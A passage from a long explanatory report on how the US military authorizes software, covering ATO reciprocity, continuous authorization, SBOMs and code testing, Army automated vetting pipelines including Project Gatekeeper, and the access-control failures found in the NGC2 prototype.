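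Pentagon leaders have been ordering reciprocity for about a decade. Terry Halvorsen, the chief information officer in the mid-2010s, signed a memo that mandated it for systems in use across the military, according to Federal News Network. Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy secretary, signed another in May 2024, DefenseScoop (2024) reported. Hicks wrote that she expected reciprocity "except when the cybersecurity risk is too great", and her memo included a way to settle disputes between officials. In the defense authorization act for fiscal 2025, Congress told the military to draft a policy requiring officials to accept security analysis that another component had already authorized, Carroll writes. The repeated orders suggest that the earlier ones had limited effect.

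The 2026 software instruction is firmer. Paragraph 3.4.d requires the Pentagon's software platforms and factories (its shared environments for building software) to produce machine-readable evidence, such as component lists, build records and scan results. It adds, "Authorizing officials will accept this standard evidence to grant reciprocity". Unlike the Hicks memo, the paragraph has no exception for excessive risk.

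This comes close to an order to approve, but probably isn't one. The same paragraph requires the evidence to state the remaining risks and known weaknesses "to inform adoption", which would be pointless if the receiving official had no choice. The more natural reading is that an official may not discard a valid scan and order another, but may refuse the software after reading the results. The paragraph applies to standard evidence from platforms and factories, so if the planning tool has an ATO based on 400 pages of documents from an Air Force base, the company cannot simply present those under 3.4.d.

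### Why officials still reassess

Suppose an Air Force official has authorized the planning tool for an unclassified exercise at one base, and an Army division in South Korea now wants it for real plans. The results of the code scan and encryption test should carry over if the version is the same. The conclusions about who has accounts, which networks the tool can reach, and what an enemy would gain from a break-in will not, so the Army official would be right to reassess them.

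The rules allow for this because, as Carroll explains, an authorization covers people and procedures as well as technology, in a specific system with a specific mission. The same program with different users and procedures counts as a different system for authorization.

A tool that handles sensitive compartmented information, a category of intelligence that agencies restrict to protect their sources and methods, also needs an ATO from the intelligence community. Pentagon reforms do not change that community's requirements, and Carroll expects these double authorizations to become more common as military AI systems take in more raw intelligence.

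The second official also signs for the risk personally, and after a breach that decision would be hard to defend on the grounds that a colleague had assessed the application as safe. According to Carroll, no mechanism held officials accountable for the consequences of delay until Congress created one in section 1521 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026. The section requires deadlines, written reasons for delays, a way to appeal and reports to Congress twice a year. Carroll thinks it is too early to tell whether it will change officials' behaviour.

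Some reassessment is justified, but much of it happens because existing assessments are hard to find and reuse. The Department of the Air Force alone has had more than two dozen authorizing officials, whose paperwork differs. They cannot search one another's repositories, so an official may not know that a usable assessment exists. Even when somebody finds one, the original official has to approve access by hand, and the receiving office has to work out which controls belong to the platform and which to the application. Many programs give up and do what Carroll calls "replication with extra steps", uploading their old documents into a new package.

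Evidence in a standard format should reduce that kind of waste, but it would not settle the disagreements about missions and risk. Carroll therefore goes further and proposes a presumption that an ATO from any military or intelligence official is good enough for use across the services. Continuous testing by AI and a published set of critical controls would support this presumption. Nuclear command systems and other especially sensitive systems would be exempt.

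Carroll's own evidence is the best argument against presuming that any official's approval is valid on every network. Programs already go "authorizing official shopping", and the lack of a public directory pushes them towards officials with a reputation for requiring less. Under that presumption, vendors would have even more reason to look for the most lenient official, whose standards would then apply everywhere. Shared critical controls could prevent this, but only if officials apply them equally strictly. The presumption should therefore wait until the common standard exists and somebody has checked that officials follow it.

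### NATO's accreditation of Maven

NATO handled Maven differently. Its communications agency confirmed in a letter of 26 June 2026 that the system met the technical requirements. NATO (2026) reports that the NATO Security Accreditation Board separately granted Maven full accreditation to operate on the alliance's classified network. SIGNAL Media reports that both decisions were announced in June.

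Before the final accreditation decision, Col. David told the Brussels conference that the task force had completed accreditation for authority to operate on NATO's secure network in less than six months, and that full accreditation would follow within weeks. AFCEA reports that David called this a record but gives no earlier time for comparison.

The main difference from the American cases is that one decision covers a wider area. The board's decision applies to a network that belongs to the alliance, and NATO now plans to extend Maven to all the headquarters under Allied Command Operations. Those headquarters can presumably rely on that decision without each getting approval from its own official, which avoids much of the need for reciprocity. Reciprocity would probably be needed again if a member country wanted to run the same software on its national network, where its own authorities decide.

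NATO's six-month accreditation also does not show that it approves software faster than the Pentagon. The task force was accrediting one installation of a product that American forces already used, and David has good reason to present the project well. Carroll looked for reliable figures on how long American ATOs take and found none, so there is no sound average to compare with NATO's six months.

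NATO did not specify in its announcement how the board will treat applications that staff add later. The board may have approved rules for adding them, or it may want to examine some of them before they are added.

### Continuous authorization

With an ordinary ATO, the official approves software that an assessor has examined. With continuous authorization, the official approves the process that produces and monitors it. An update to the planning tool would then go roughly like this:

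1. The company submits a new version.
2. Automated checks test it, scan it for known weaknesses and compare its settings with the approved ones.
3. If it passes, the operator releases it to users without asking the official for a new decision.
4. Monitoring tools keep reporting on the new version. If the risk rises above what the official accepted, the official can stop updates or withdraw the authorization.

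Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit, drew wide attention to continuous authorization to operate (ATO) in 2018. Carroll writes that the Pentagon set department-wide criteria in 2024, which require continuous monitoring of controls, active cyber defence and a development process with security built in. Continuous authorization made updates much faster for programs that qualified but did not make the first ATO easier. Most claims of an "ATO in a day" come from programs that had already built the necessary tools and persuaded an official, so they are a poor basis for a new vendor's first-year plan.

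An outside application can also make it unclear whose process the official approved. If the company builds the planning tool on its own computers and delivers a finished container, the platform's checks cover only that container. They can find a library with a known flaw, but may not detect code that an intruder altered at the company before delivery. An official who wants assurance against such tampering has to extend the approved process into the company, or at least demand trustworthy records from it.

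Automated checks find only the problems they were designed to detect. An update that halves a battalion's assumed fuel consumption may pass every security scan and still make the tool's plans dangerous. Monitoring only the code will also not detect a change in use, such as the division loading real plans into a tool approved for exercises.

Monitoring is difficult even without these complications. The Pentagon has formally required it since 2014, yet Carroll ranks it among the least consistently performed parts of the Risk Management Framework. The official's staff must often watch hundreds of systems. The rules call for a new review after a "significant" change but do not define the word precisely, so program managers must either release an update based on their own interpretation or delay a repair for months. Security teams may also ask for administrator access to applications they do not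 understand, and could cause the outages they are supposed to prevent.

### The Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct

The Pentagon announced the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct in September 2025 to address many of these complaints. The Department of War described the old framework as "overly reliant on static checklists and manual processes". Earlier that year, Katie Arrington, then performing the duties of chief information officer, called ATOs "stupid" and "archaic", according to Carroll.

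The construct has five phases. The Department of Defense's *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct*, a one-page chart, matches them to the seven steps of the older framework. For the planning tool they would run roughly as follows:

1. Design (prepare, categorize and select). A team chooses the security requirements. It includes the mission's owner, engineers and a cybersecurity service provider, the organisation that will monitor and defend the tool.
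2. Build (implement). The company puts the protections in place and starts sending data to the monitoring system.
3. Test (assess). Analysts review automated test results, the company repairs weaknesses, and testers try to break into the tool if it is high-risk.
4. Onboard (authorize). The service provider reviews the risk, validates the critical controls and connects the tool to the Pentagon's network. It can also connect it only partly, with isolation and further review.
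5. Operations (monitor). Dashboards show risks as they appear, and a watch officer can decide to disconnect the tool.

All seven of the old steps remain. The larger changes are that monitoring starts before deployment and that the watch officer can act within hours instead of waiting for an authorization to expire. The authorizing official does not appear in the chart, although someone must still sign.

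Ten principles, or tenets, accompany the phases, and several matter directly to hosted software. The Department of Defense's *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct Strategic Tenets* calls on organisations to share "security controls, policies, or risks" and to accept each other's assessments. Sharing risks matters because an application that inherits a platform's protection also inherits any fault in it. Another tenet emphasises critical controls, the ones that matter most. This could save the planning tool's maker from treating all 300 items as equally urgent, but in August 2026 Carroll was still urging the Pentagon to publish these controls. Until it does, vendors have to ask the official's staff which controls are critical.

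Carroll expects the construct to help most with containerized applications in a cloud, on platforms that already provide many controls. The planning tool at headquarters fits that description fairly well. The benefit is less clear for commercial software that was not designed to government standards, or for systems in the field that can't send monitoring data continuously.

Some practitioners doubted from the start that the change was substantial. In AFCEA's *Defense Industry Welcomes Initial CSRMC Policy*, Magdalena LoGrande, an engineer at the contractor Sigma Defense, welcomed the direction but asked, "Is it just a name change?" Michael Smith of the security company DigiCert said that leaders always promise to end checklists, and that any process built on controls and proof of each one tends to produce another checklist.

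### Implementation by late 2026

The construct launched as a two-page outline and a graphic, according to AFCEA, and the government shutdown that autumn delayed its implementation plan and funding. Before the release, Arrington said that it "shouldn't be a document" but a culture, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *New DOW Cyber Construct Aims for ‘Machine-Speed’ Defense*.

Progress since then has been hard to see from outside. In March, Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, told a House subcommittee that a "bottom-up review" of risk management was under way and that the Pentagon would refine the ATO process. The written testimony, *Transforming the Department of War's Technology Ecosystem and Cybersecurity Program* (Davies, 2026), does not name the construct. Later in the year, at a conference in Baltimore, Davies said the Pentagon was "already moving out on overhauling"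 the framework and the ATO process, and would make reciprocity a foundation of it. GovCIO Media & Research's *Pentagon CIO Says RMF, ATO Reforms Underway* describes those reforms as building on the construct. In August, Carroll judged that nobody could yet assess how well the construct worked.

The September software instruction turned some of the same ideas into rules. It directs components to use continuous authorization and officials to accept standard evidence. But it also keeps the ATO, requires periodic independent government testing in addition to automated testing, and omits the construct from its list of acronyms. The Department of War's policy library still lists Instruction 8510.01, the rulebook for the Risk Management Framework, under the department's new name, so the entry is not just left over from before the announcement.

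The construct therefore seems only partly in place. It has set the direction of policy, and some offices may already work in its five phases, but the public record does not show that it has replaced the older framework across the Pentagon. A company bringing its planning tool to a platform now should expect to seek an ordinary ATO, and would be wise to produce its evidence in machine-readable form from the start.

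## What code scans and software records show about an application

Machine-readable evidence about an application comes from records of what the software contains and how its maker built it, and from tests for faults in the code or the running program. No single record or test reveals every problem, so when a vendor says its application passed, an authorizing official needs to ask which checks it passed.

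Suppose the company's planning tool has six faults that the company doesn't know about:

- The tool opens map files with a library that has a published flaw.
- An intruder has swapped the finished container on the company's download server for an altered copy.
- The search box sends whatever the user types straight to the database.
- The tool keeps an officer's session open after the officer logs off.
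- A malformed map file crashes the tool.
- An officer in one brigade can export another brigade's plan.

### Software bills of materials and build provenance

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. An entry usually gives the component's name, version and supplier, and shows which other component required it. A company might choose 15 libraries for a planning tool, and those might depend on 200 more that nobody at the company has examined. An assessor can compare the list with public databases of known flaws, and would find a map library with a known flaw within seconds.

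An application's software bill of materials (SBOM) is at least as useful after approval as before it. When researchers publish a new flaw in a software component, the platform operator can search the SBOMs of all hosted applications for that component instead of writing to every vendor.

An SBOM cannot reveal a flaw that nobody has published, or a fault in code that the company wrote itself. It can also cause false alarms, because the planning tool may include a flawed library without ever using the flawed part. The list may also be incomplete. If a programmer copied 300 lines from another project, the software that generates the SBOM will probably miss them.

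Build provenance is a verifiable record of where a program came from and how its maker built it. For the planning tool it would work like this:

1. The company's build server fetches a particular version of the source code and turns it into a container.
2. The server calculates the container's fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character.
3. The server writes the fingerprint, the source version and the build instructions into a record and signs it with a secret digital key.
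4. The platform operator calculates the fingerprint of the container that arrived and compares it with the signed record.

The intruder's copy has a different fingerprint, so the operator would reject it. Provenance gives much less protection if the intruder changed the source code before the build. The record would then accurately describe how the company built a compromised program. An intruder who controls the build server may also be able to sign false records.

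### Tests of the code and the running program

Static analysis examines code without running it. It traces how data moves through the program and flags dangerous routes, such as one from the search box to the database that would let an attacker type in a database command and read every plan. Static analysis covers code that users rarely reach, but it also flags a lot of harmless code and does not account for how the operator will configure the tool on the platform.

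Dynamic analysis tests the program while it runs. A scanner sends it requests, as a user or an attacker would, and checks the responses. If the scanner logs off and then tries the old session again, it will find that the session still works. It may also find the search-box fault, which is helpful if the static analysis listed that warning among 400 others. But dynamic analysis covers only the functions the scanner reaches. Without a working account, it may get no further than the log-in page.

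Fuzz testing runs a program on huge numbers of malformed inputs to find ones that crash it. A good fuzzer keeps the inputs that reach new parts of the code and varies them further. It might eventually produce a map file with a road count of -1 that crashes the planning tool, though this can take hours or days. Fuzzing is also poor at finding faults that cause no crash, such as the tool sending a plan to the wrong officer.

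In a penetration test, skilled testers attack the system with a goal, such as reading another brigade's plan. They might log on as an ordinary officer, notice that each exported plan has a number in its address, try the next number, and get the other brigade's plan. Automated scanners often miss such faults because they lack information about who should have access to which plan. However, a penetration test is expensive, its results depend on the testers' skill and the days available, and they apply only to the version tested.

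### Onebrief's account of its approval

Onebrief makes planning software and is one of the nine companies building applications for NGC2. According to its *Foundation for Modern Mission Command* (2026), the company submitted results from three kinds of test before the Army let it deploy the software in the 4th Infantry Division's prototype.

One was a scan with the Assured Compliance Assessment Solution, which the Pentagon uses to look for known weaknesses in computers and networks. The scan was "authenticated", meaning the scanner logged on to the system and could check its installed software and settings. The other two were static and dynamic tests of the application.

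Onebrief writes that two groups outside the company, the division's cybersecurity service provider and the staff who handle the division's authorization records, then reviewed the results. It says the information system security manager, who manages a system's day-to-day security, and the authorizing official approved the application after that review.

Onebrief does not mention an SBOM, build provenance, fuzz testing or a penetration test. The Army may still have asked for some of them, since a company's announcement isn't a full record of its approval. Onebrief says that it "meets the standard" but doesn't publish how many weaknesses the tests found or which ones the official accepted. Its account is useful evidence of the order of the steps, but Onebrief is selling the product, and a buyer can't judge from the account how secure it is.

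### Instruction 8430.01

The Department of War's software instruction, DoWI 8430.01, took effect about six months after Onebrief's announcement and requires more. All software on the Pentagon's networks must have "machine-readable evidence of its component composition, build integrity, and application security", which in practice means an SBOM, provenance and test results. The instruction makes this evidence a condition for operating the software and a required input to risk management, but an authorizing official still has to weigh it.

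The SBOM must include components from outside suppliers, open-source code and anything those components depend on. For the planning tool, the company would have to list all 215 libraries, not just the 15 it chose. The instruction's definition allows for gaps, but the list should state where they are, so that an official who receives an incomplete list knows where to ask questions.

The provenance rule is harder to apply to commercial products. It requires military organisations to produce all covered software with a secure, automated build process, and "covered software" includes software they buy. The Army cannot run the planning tool's build server, so it presumably has to write the requirement into the contract and rely on the company's signed records.

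The instruction lists static and dynamic analysis, fuzz testing, penetration testing and secure-code reviews as kinds of testing evidence but does not define them. Ten minutes of fuzzing and a week of it could both appear in an evidence package as "fuzz testing". The Pentagon's separate manuals and its Cybersecurity Knowledge Service may set firmer standards, but an official reading the package should still check how long each test ran and how much of the code it covered.

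Even with automation, the instruction requires software teams to arrange periodic cyber tests by independent government testers, who check earlier findings, "explore attack paths" and judge how well the software withstands attack. Other adversarial tests must cover the build pipeline and source code repositories as well as the running application. This matters because the company's build server may be easier to attack than the Army's platform. The instruction sets no interval for the independent tests, so soldiers could receive many versions of a fast-changing application between tests.

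Vendors must also report critical or actively exploited vulnerabilities by the deadline the Pentagon's chief information officer sets, or they can lose permission to deploy or keep operating. This requirement covers flaws that all the tests miss, since a vendor may learn about a flaw from another customer long after the Army's assessors have finished.

A military organisation can request an exception through an online portal. The instruction gives no criteria for granting one, so its practical effect will depend partly on how often the Pentagon approves these requests.

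### The exclusion for research and prototypes

The instruction excludes software developed with money from four of the budget activities in the Pentagon's research budget: basic research, applied research, advanced technology development, and advanced component development and prototypes. The exclusion ends when the software "transitions into acquisition or operational use". Excluding a laboratory experiment that may never reach a soldier makes sense, but excluding a prototype that a division takes on exercise and then keeps is riskier, because the instruction does not define "operational use".

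Public documents do not show whether the exclusion would have covered the NGC2 prototype, and the word "prototype" in its contracts does not answer the question. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026), a report from Congress's audit office, says the Army acquired Anduril's and Lockheed Martin's software under a legal authority for prototype agreements. That authority governs how the Army may make a contract, while the exclusion depends on which part of the budget paid for the work.

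The most relevant budget line is "Army Tactical Command & Control Hardware & Software", for which the Army requested $433.3 million in fiscal 2026, up from $134.2 million the year before. The Department of the Army's *Exhibit R-1 FY 2026 President's Budget* (2025) lists it under Budget Activity 5, system development and demonstration, which the instruction does not exclude. *Army Tactical Command & Control Hardware & Software*, a summary by the commercial budget tracker HigherGov, includes NGC2's data-layer and application-layer projects in the same line. Software developed with that money would therefore fall under the instruction.

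However, the Army had made both prototype agreements by August 2025, when it was still spending the previous year's budget. None of these documents connects the agreements to a budget line. That year's budget also had $40.4 million for prototyping by the Army's cross-functional teams, in Budget Activity 4, which the instruction does exclude. One of those teams oversaw the modernization of the Army's battlefield networks at the time, so some of the prototype's funding could have come from that money.

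Which budget line paid to develop NGC2 will matter less as the software spreads, because the exclusion ends once soldiers use it in operations. U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026) reports that on 29 July the Army declared itself ready to scale NGC2 across the force. For newer work, vendors will need the current budget documents, because the Army has consolidated about half the budget lines in its command and control portfolio for fiscal 2027, according to Defense Daily's *Army Details Request For Budget Line Consolidation In FY '27*.

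### Software Fast Track

The Pentagon began asking companies about this kind of evidence well before the instruction. In April 2025 Katie Arrington, then its information chief, signed a memo that launched the Software Fast Track initiative to change how the Pentagon acquires, tests and authorizes software. *DoD CIO's Software Fast Track (SWFT) Initiative*, a set of Pentagon slides by Carpenter, outlines the plan. Suppliers would submit evidence that their software met known requirements, an outside assessor would check it, the Pentagon would decide whether to approve the software, and automated monitoring would follow. The slides give a 90-day deadline for a framework and implementation plan.

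The Pentagon also put three sets of questions to industry and received 420 responses in total. Of the companies that answered the set about tools, 90 percent said they would provide an SBOM and 96 percent said they would share the results of their own risk assessments, according to the Department of War's *SWFT RFI Combined Summary*.

Only 68 percent of the companies in that 90 percent, or about 61 percent of all the companies, clearly meant that they could provide SBOMs for their own software. The others meant SBOMs for someone else's software or left it unclear. The companies also had an obvious reason to seem cooperative, since the Pentagon was asking as a potential customer.

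Of the companies, 98 percent offered documents used in security assessments, such as vulnerability reports. Only 22 percent offered plans of action, which list repairs and the dates they are due. An official deciding whether to tolerate the planning tool's flawed map library for six weeks needs such a plan as much as the scan that found the flaw.

The respondents' complaints may be more informative than their promises. Many did not know what would count as a valid statement that they followed secure development practices, or whether they could make it themselves. Some had trouble getting complete information from their suppliers. They noted that reconstructing a component list from finished software can give inconsistent and inaccurate results. Others warned that the cost of tools, staff and outside assessments could force small businesses to stop selling software to the Pentagon.

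The September 2026 instruction calls for much of the evidence that Software Fast Track proposed to collect, but does not list Arrington's memo among its references. Vendors cannot tell from the instruction how it relates to Software Fast Track.

### Army Cyber Command's pipeline

Army Cyber Command has built and already uses an automated process for authorizing software. Wills (2026) writes in the command's own news story, *ArCTIC platform reduces program authorization time from months to hours*, that the process originated with a COVID-19 contact-tracing app. In 2021 the app spent six months in security review because of a change to one line of code, according to Capt. Ivan Alexander Chubb, who leads one of the command's software teams. His team's frustration led to a standard set of automated checks on a shared development platform.

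Anyone with a common access card, the Pentagon's smart card, can upload software to the platform. Lt. Col. Brent Stone, who leads research and development at the command's innovation center, says the automated assessment takes about five minutes. The assessment produces a report for security officials. Wills writes that this has cut approval time from seven months to an average of two hours.

The five minutes covers the machine's checks, while the two hours presumably includes the officials' decision. The story omits how many applications were averaged and whether they were small internal programs or large commercial products. A drop from seven months to two hours is believable for a one-line change to an app that officials already know, but it would be much more surprising for the planning tool's first approval.

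Five minutes is enough to compare an SBOM with a database and run a fair amount of static analysis, but not for thorough fuzzing, let alone a human penetration test. Yet Stone says that software with all green lights is "trusted to be secure enough" to run on most of the Army's systems, regardless of their classification. The planning tool could get all green lights in five minutes and still let one brigade export another's plan. An official might accept that risk in a training exercise, but should be much more reluctant to accept it on a Secret network during a war.

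### Project Gatekeeper

Project Gatekeeper extends the Army's automated checks to commercial vendors. Mitchell (2026) reported in *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models* that it went live on 23 October 2026. A company can submit code to the Army's development platform even before it bids for a contract, and it gets near-immediate feedback. Gabe Chiulli, the Army's acting chief information officer, wants companies to be able to log in, submit their code and get a "green check mark" within minutes.

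For now, Gatekeeper users need a common access card. Chiulli says that Gatekeeper is meant to help companies that have no relationship with the government, but those companies are the least likely to have a card. Gatekeeper will therefore mostly help vendors that already have ties to the government until the Army lets others in through Login.gov, the government's public log-in service, as it plans to do.

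The check mark's exact meaning is unclear. *Army plans to work with OpenAI on Project Gatekeeper* (Harper, 2026) quotes Chiulli calling it a "first initial vetting" but also saying that it shows code is "good enough for our networks". After the checks, the code moves into an IL5 environment, and the company can offer its product to a secure Army enclave.

A first vetting normally comes before an authorization decision, but "good enough for our networks" sounds like the decision itself. Both descriptions could be accurate if an authorizing official agreed in advance that any application with a check mark may run in a particular enclave with particular data. Without such an agreement, the check mark can only be evidence for a later decision. The automated checks examine the planning tool before anyone has decided which division will use it or what plans it will hold.

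AI models are due to be added to the process in stages, starting with OpenAI's. On 20 November Chiulli expected this to happen "into the next quarter", which would be early 2027. The Army is working with OpenAI on what to check first, because it does not want to pay a model to repeat what existing scanners do well. Other commercial and open-source models will probably follow. Chiulli will encourage companies to use their own accounts with the AI providers, so that each company pays for its own scans and only it can see the logs. Those logs may describe unfixed flaws in its code.

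A capable AI model might notice that the code never checks the officer's brigade, and so find the export fault that ordinary scanners miss. But AI checks will also make mistakes. The Department of War's summary of industry responses warns of false positives and negatives, results that officials cannot explain, and tampering with the models. Before giving an AI's approval much more weight than another scan, an official should want to know how often the AI finds flaws that testers have planted.

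### What a pass means

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how much an official can learn when an application passes its scans. The numbers do not describe Gatekeeper or any other real pipeline. Suppose vendors submit 1,000 applications, and 2 percent have a serious hidden flaw. Suppose also that the scans catch 60 percent of the flawed applications and wrongly fail 5 percent of the sound ones.

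| | Seriously flawed | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |
| Fail the scans | 12 | 49 | 61 |
| Pass the scans | 8 | 931 | 939 |

Of the 939 applications that pass, 8 are flawed, or about 0.9 percent, so an official who approves a single passing application would be right more than 99 times in 100.

A platform hosts many applications, though. If 40 run together and their flaws are independent, the chance that at least one is seriously flawed is 1 − (931/939)^40, or about 29 percent. Without scans, it would be about 55 percent. The scans are well worth running, but the operator should still design the platform as if one of its applications is flawed.

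Real flaws are not independent, because applications share components. If ten of the 40 applications use the same flawed map library, all ten are flawed. For a given average number of flawed applications, this clustering makes it less likely that the platform has any, but means it has more of them when it does. It also makes a good set of SBOMs more valuable, since the operator can use them to find all ten at once.

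Only 12 of the 61 applications that fail the scan have a serious flaw, so about four in five failures are false alarms. Developers who see that many false alarms may start to treat every warning as a nuisance, including the valid ones.

### Does easier access lower the standard?

Mitchell quotes David Wright, chief architect for the Army's Software and Innovation Center, as saying before Gatekeeper went live that the idea was "not to lessen the security requirements" but to make the process more accessible, so that vendors learn what to correct before their software enters an Army environment.

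This is a convincing defence of early feedback. If the planning tool's maker learns about the search-box fault in October instead of the following June, the Army gets a better tool sooner without relaxing any rules. Slow paperwork does not by itself uncover flaws. The six-month review of the contact-tracing app, for example, caused a delay and achieved little.

The defence is weaker if the check mark replaces later testing. In the example, suppose penetration testers examine the 939 passing applications and catch half of the remaining flawed ones. The chance of at least one serious flaw among 40 applications then falls from 29 percent to about 16 percent. If officials skip that test because an application already has its check mark, they lose this reduction in risk even though the written requirements have not changed. The instruction's rule on independent government tests should prevent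 this, but only if the tests happen often enough.

Wider access can also raise the risk even if the requirements stay the same. Companies new to military work may submit weaker code. If 4 percent of submissions were flawed instead of 2 percent, there would be about a 50 percent chance that at least one of 40 applications that passed the same scans had a serious flaw. An attacker could submit hostile code repeatedly, adjusting it until it passed, unless the Army checks identities carefully and watches for repeated submissions.

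Even if Wright is right about the requirements, the applications on Army networks may not be as safe as before. To find out, the Army could give penetration testers a random sample of the applications that pass and publish how many have serious flaws.

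## Access control and isolation between hosted applications

The operator of a platform with dozens of applications should expect to host a flawed one eventually, even if all of them passed their scans. The harm a flawed application can do depends largely on what it can access. An intruder who takes over an application for fuel records learns only about fuel, unless the application can also read other data, such as the division's target list.

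Both kinds of data are likely to end up on one platform. According to Ceder, the Army wants NGC2 and its applications to share information across six "warfighting functions", which include fires (artillery and other strikes) and sustainment (mainly supply and repair).

### A logistics application and a target list

Suppose a vendor's logistics application forecasts how much fuel and ammunition each battalion will need, and it runs on a platform that also holds the target list. A supply sergeant using the application needs stock levels and delivery routes, but not the target list.

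Authentication establishes the identity of a user or program. Requiring a smart card and a PIN to log on to a sergeant's tablet keeps out a stranger who finds it, but not one who picks it up while the sergeant is still logged on. The logon requirement also doesn't stop the sergeant from selling secrets.

Authentication also has to be practical. Maj. Gen. Patrick Ellis, who commands the 4th Infantry Division, told Axios that an earlier version of the NGC2 tablet software made soldiers enter long passwords repeatedly while wearing combat gloves in moving vehicles. Commanders pushed the vendors to replace this with a single log-in. That is easier for soldiers, but anyone holding an unlocked tablet may now be able to open every application its owner can use, so limits on each user's access matter more.

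Authorization here means automatically checking, on each request, what an identified user or program may do. It is separate from the authorizing official's ATO. When the sergeant opens a stock record, the platform's data service finds a matching permission and returns the record. If the sergeant tries to open the target list, the service returns an error.

Least privilege is the rule that each user or program gets only the access its task requires. It has to cover applications as well as their users. Many applications fetch data through their own accounts, and an engineer short of time may give such an account read access to everything to avoid errors. A sergeant without permission to read a target list could then get it through the application. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem.

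The usual remedy is to check both the user's permission and the application's, as the data service did for the planning tool's fuel request. An intelligence officer who is allowed to see targets then cannot pull them into the logistics application, and neither can an intruder who has taken over that application. This check is also relevant to AI agents that act with a user's permissions.

Least privilege cannot protect information that an application needs. A logistics application arranging delivery of 400 artillery shells to a battery by Thursday must hold the quantity, place and date. An enemy who reads the delivery order can guess much about the artillery fire planned around that day without seeing the target list.

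Role-based access control, one of two common ways to write permissions, ties them to jobs. A supply sergeant, for example, gets the role "battalion supply", which gives access to stock records but not targets. Roles are quick to set up, but a system can need a lot of them. Ten jobs in 12 battalions at three levels of classification could require 360 roles, and busy administrators tend to hand out a few broad ones instead.

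Attribute-based access control grants or denies each request based on facts about the user, the data and the circumstances. For example, a rule might let people read a delivery record if they are cleared for its classification, belong to the receiving brigade and are using an Army device. If a soldier moves to another brigade, their access changes as soon as their personnel record does. However, every piece of data needs an accurate label. If somebody labels a target list as a supply document, the platform will show it to anyone allowed to read supply documents.

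Audit logging records who did what and when, but it doesn't block anything. If a sergeant's account opens 3,000 delivery records at two in the morning, an analyst can notice, and investigators can later work out what leaked. This works only if someone reads the log and it is stored where an intruder can't erase it.

Isolation keeps each application's code, memory, storage and network connections separate from those of the others. If an attacker takes over a logistics application with a malicious delivery file, good isolation stops the attacker from reading a targeting application's memory or connecting to it directly. The attacker can still use the logistics application's permitted connection to the data service, so isolation works best with least privilege. Isolation also cannot prevent a platform-wide loss if the integration layer fails.

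Intruders often move from a weak system to a more valuable one. DoW Inspector General (2026), a report from the Pentagon's internal watchdog, warns that irregular scanning and slow repairs could let adversaries move within the department's network and reach sensitive mission data. The warning concerns Pentagon networks in general, not NGC2.

### The memo of 5 September 2025

The NGC2 prototype lacked several of these protections in September 2025. Gabriele Chiulli, who later presented Project Gatekeeper, was then the Army's chief technology officer and the prototype's authorizing official. Chiulli described the problems in an internal memo on 5 September. Breaking Defense obtained the memo and reported on it on 1 October, and Reuters reported on it two days later.

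Stone (2025), in *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk,' US Army memo*, quotes Chiulli as writing, "We cannot control who sees what." Any authorized user could reach all the applications and data, regardless of clearance or need. The platform also kept no log of what users did, so the Army would have had no record if someone read data they were not cleared for or did not need.

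dev.ua's *US Army finds critical cyber threats in Anduril and Palantir's NGC2 control* attributes the unlimited access to a lack of role-based access control. Roles are among the most basic ways to restrict users, so the prototype was missing more than a refinement.

Chiulli also found that the platform hosted third-party applications that the Army had not assessed. One had 25 high-severity vulnerabilities in its code. Three others each had over 200 vulnerabilities that still needed assessment.

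Chiulli concluded that the Army had to treat the system as "very high risk" because of the state of the platform and its third-party applications. The specific fear was that an adversary could gain "persistent undetectable access". The missing controls together made this more likely than any one of them would have alone. An intruder with one stolen account could have read everything on the platform without leaving a trace in any user log.

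Chiulli's memo lists the dangers as insider threats, external attacks and "data spillage", in which classified information ends up somewhere it is not allowed to be (Pomerleau, *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*). Chiulli also saw a "rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight" in how the Army was running the project (Collins, 2025, *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks*).

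Anduril had won the $100 million prototype contract only months earlier. Stone writes that the company boasted of having a prototype working in a battlefield test eight weeks after the award.

### Faults of the platform and faults of the applications

The missing access limits and logs were faults of the platform. Even with a flawless application, a logistics company could not stop other people on the platform from reading the target list. Only the Army and the companies building the shared layers could fix these faults.

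The vulnerabilities were in the four applications themselves, and their makers had to repair them. Hosting applications that the Army had not assessed was a failure of governance, and whoever admitted them was presumably partly responsible.

One application had 25 vulnerabilities that had already been rated high severity. Each of the other three had more than 200 findings that still needed assessment. Code scanners raise many false alarms, so the number that an attacker could use may have been far smaller. But the Army was hosting those three applications without having worked out which findings were real, which is a good reason for an authorizing official to worry.

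Weak access control on the platform also makes every flaw in an application more serious. If the platform strictly limits what each application can reach, a flaw in a weather application exposes mostly weather data, but on the platform Chiulli described, the same flaw could have given an attacker access to the target list. An assessor there would have had to treat the least important application almost as strictly as the most important one.

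### Replies from Anduril, Palantir and the Army

Anduril told Reuters that the memo was "an outdated snapshot, not the current state of the program" and said its teams had already addressed the concerns in the normal course of development. The reply is plausible, because the memo was four weeks old by then and a prototype can change a lot in that time. Anduril also in effect admitted that the problems had been real. Stone's report of the statement does not list what Anduril changed, so an outsider can't tell which problems were fixed.

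Palantir replied more narrowly that "No vulnerabilities were found in the Palantir platform." Its shares closed down 7.5 percent that Friday, so it had reason to choose its words carefully. The statement may well be true, since none of the quoted passages attributes a code vulnerability to Palantir's software.

But the reply does not address the memo's criticism, because Chiulli was judging NGC2 as a whole, not just Palantir's part of it. Unlimited access also need not come from a vulnerability in anyone's code, since engineers can configure software with no known flaws to let every user see everything. The press accounts do not establish whose component should have enforced the limits, so they don't show whether Palantir was at fault.

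GuruFocus' *Palantir falls on Army memo flagging security risks in battlefield system* reports that Palantir also pointed to its IL5 and IL6 authorizations. Those authorizations do not show whether a supply sergeant using NGC2 can open a target list.

Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer at the time and Chiulli's supervisor, responded for the Army in an interview with Reuters. He said that many of the issues had been fixed within weeks or even days. "I think there's only one application that still has some vulnerabilities," he added. He also expected that the Army might soon give Palantir's cloud service continuous authorization, which would speed up repairs.

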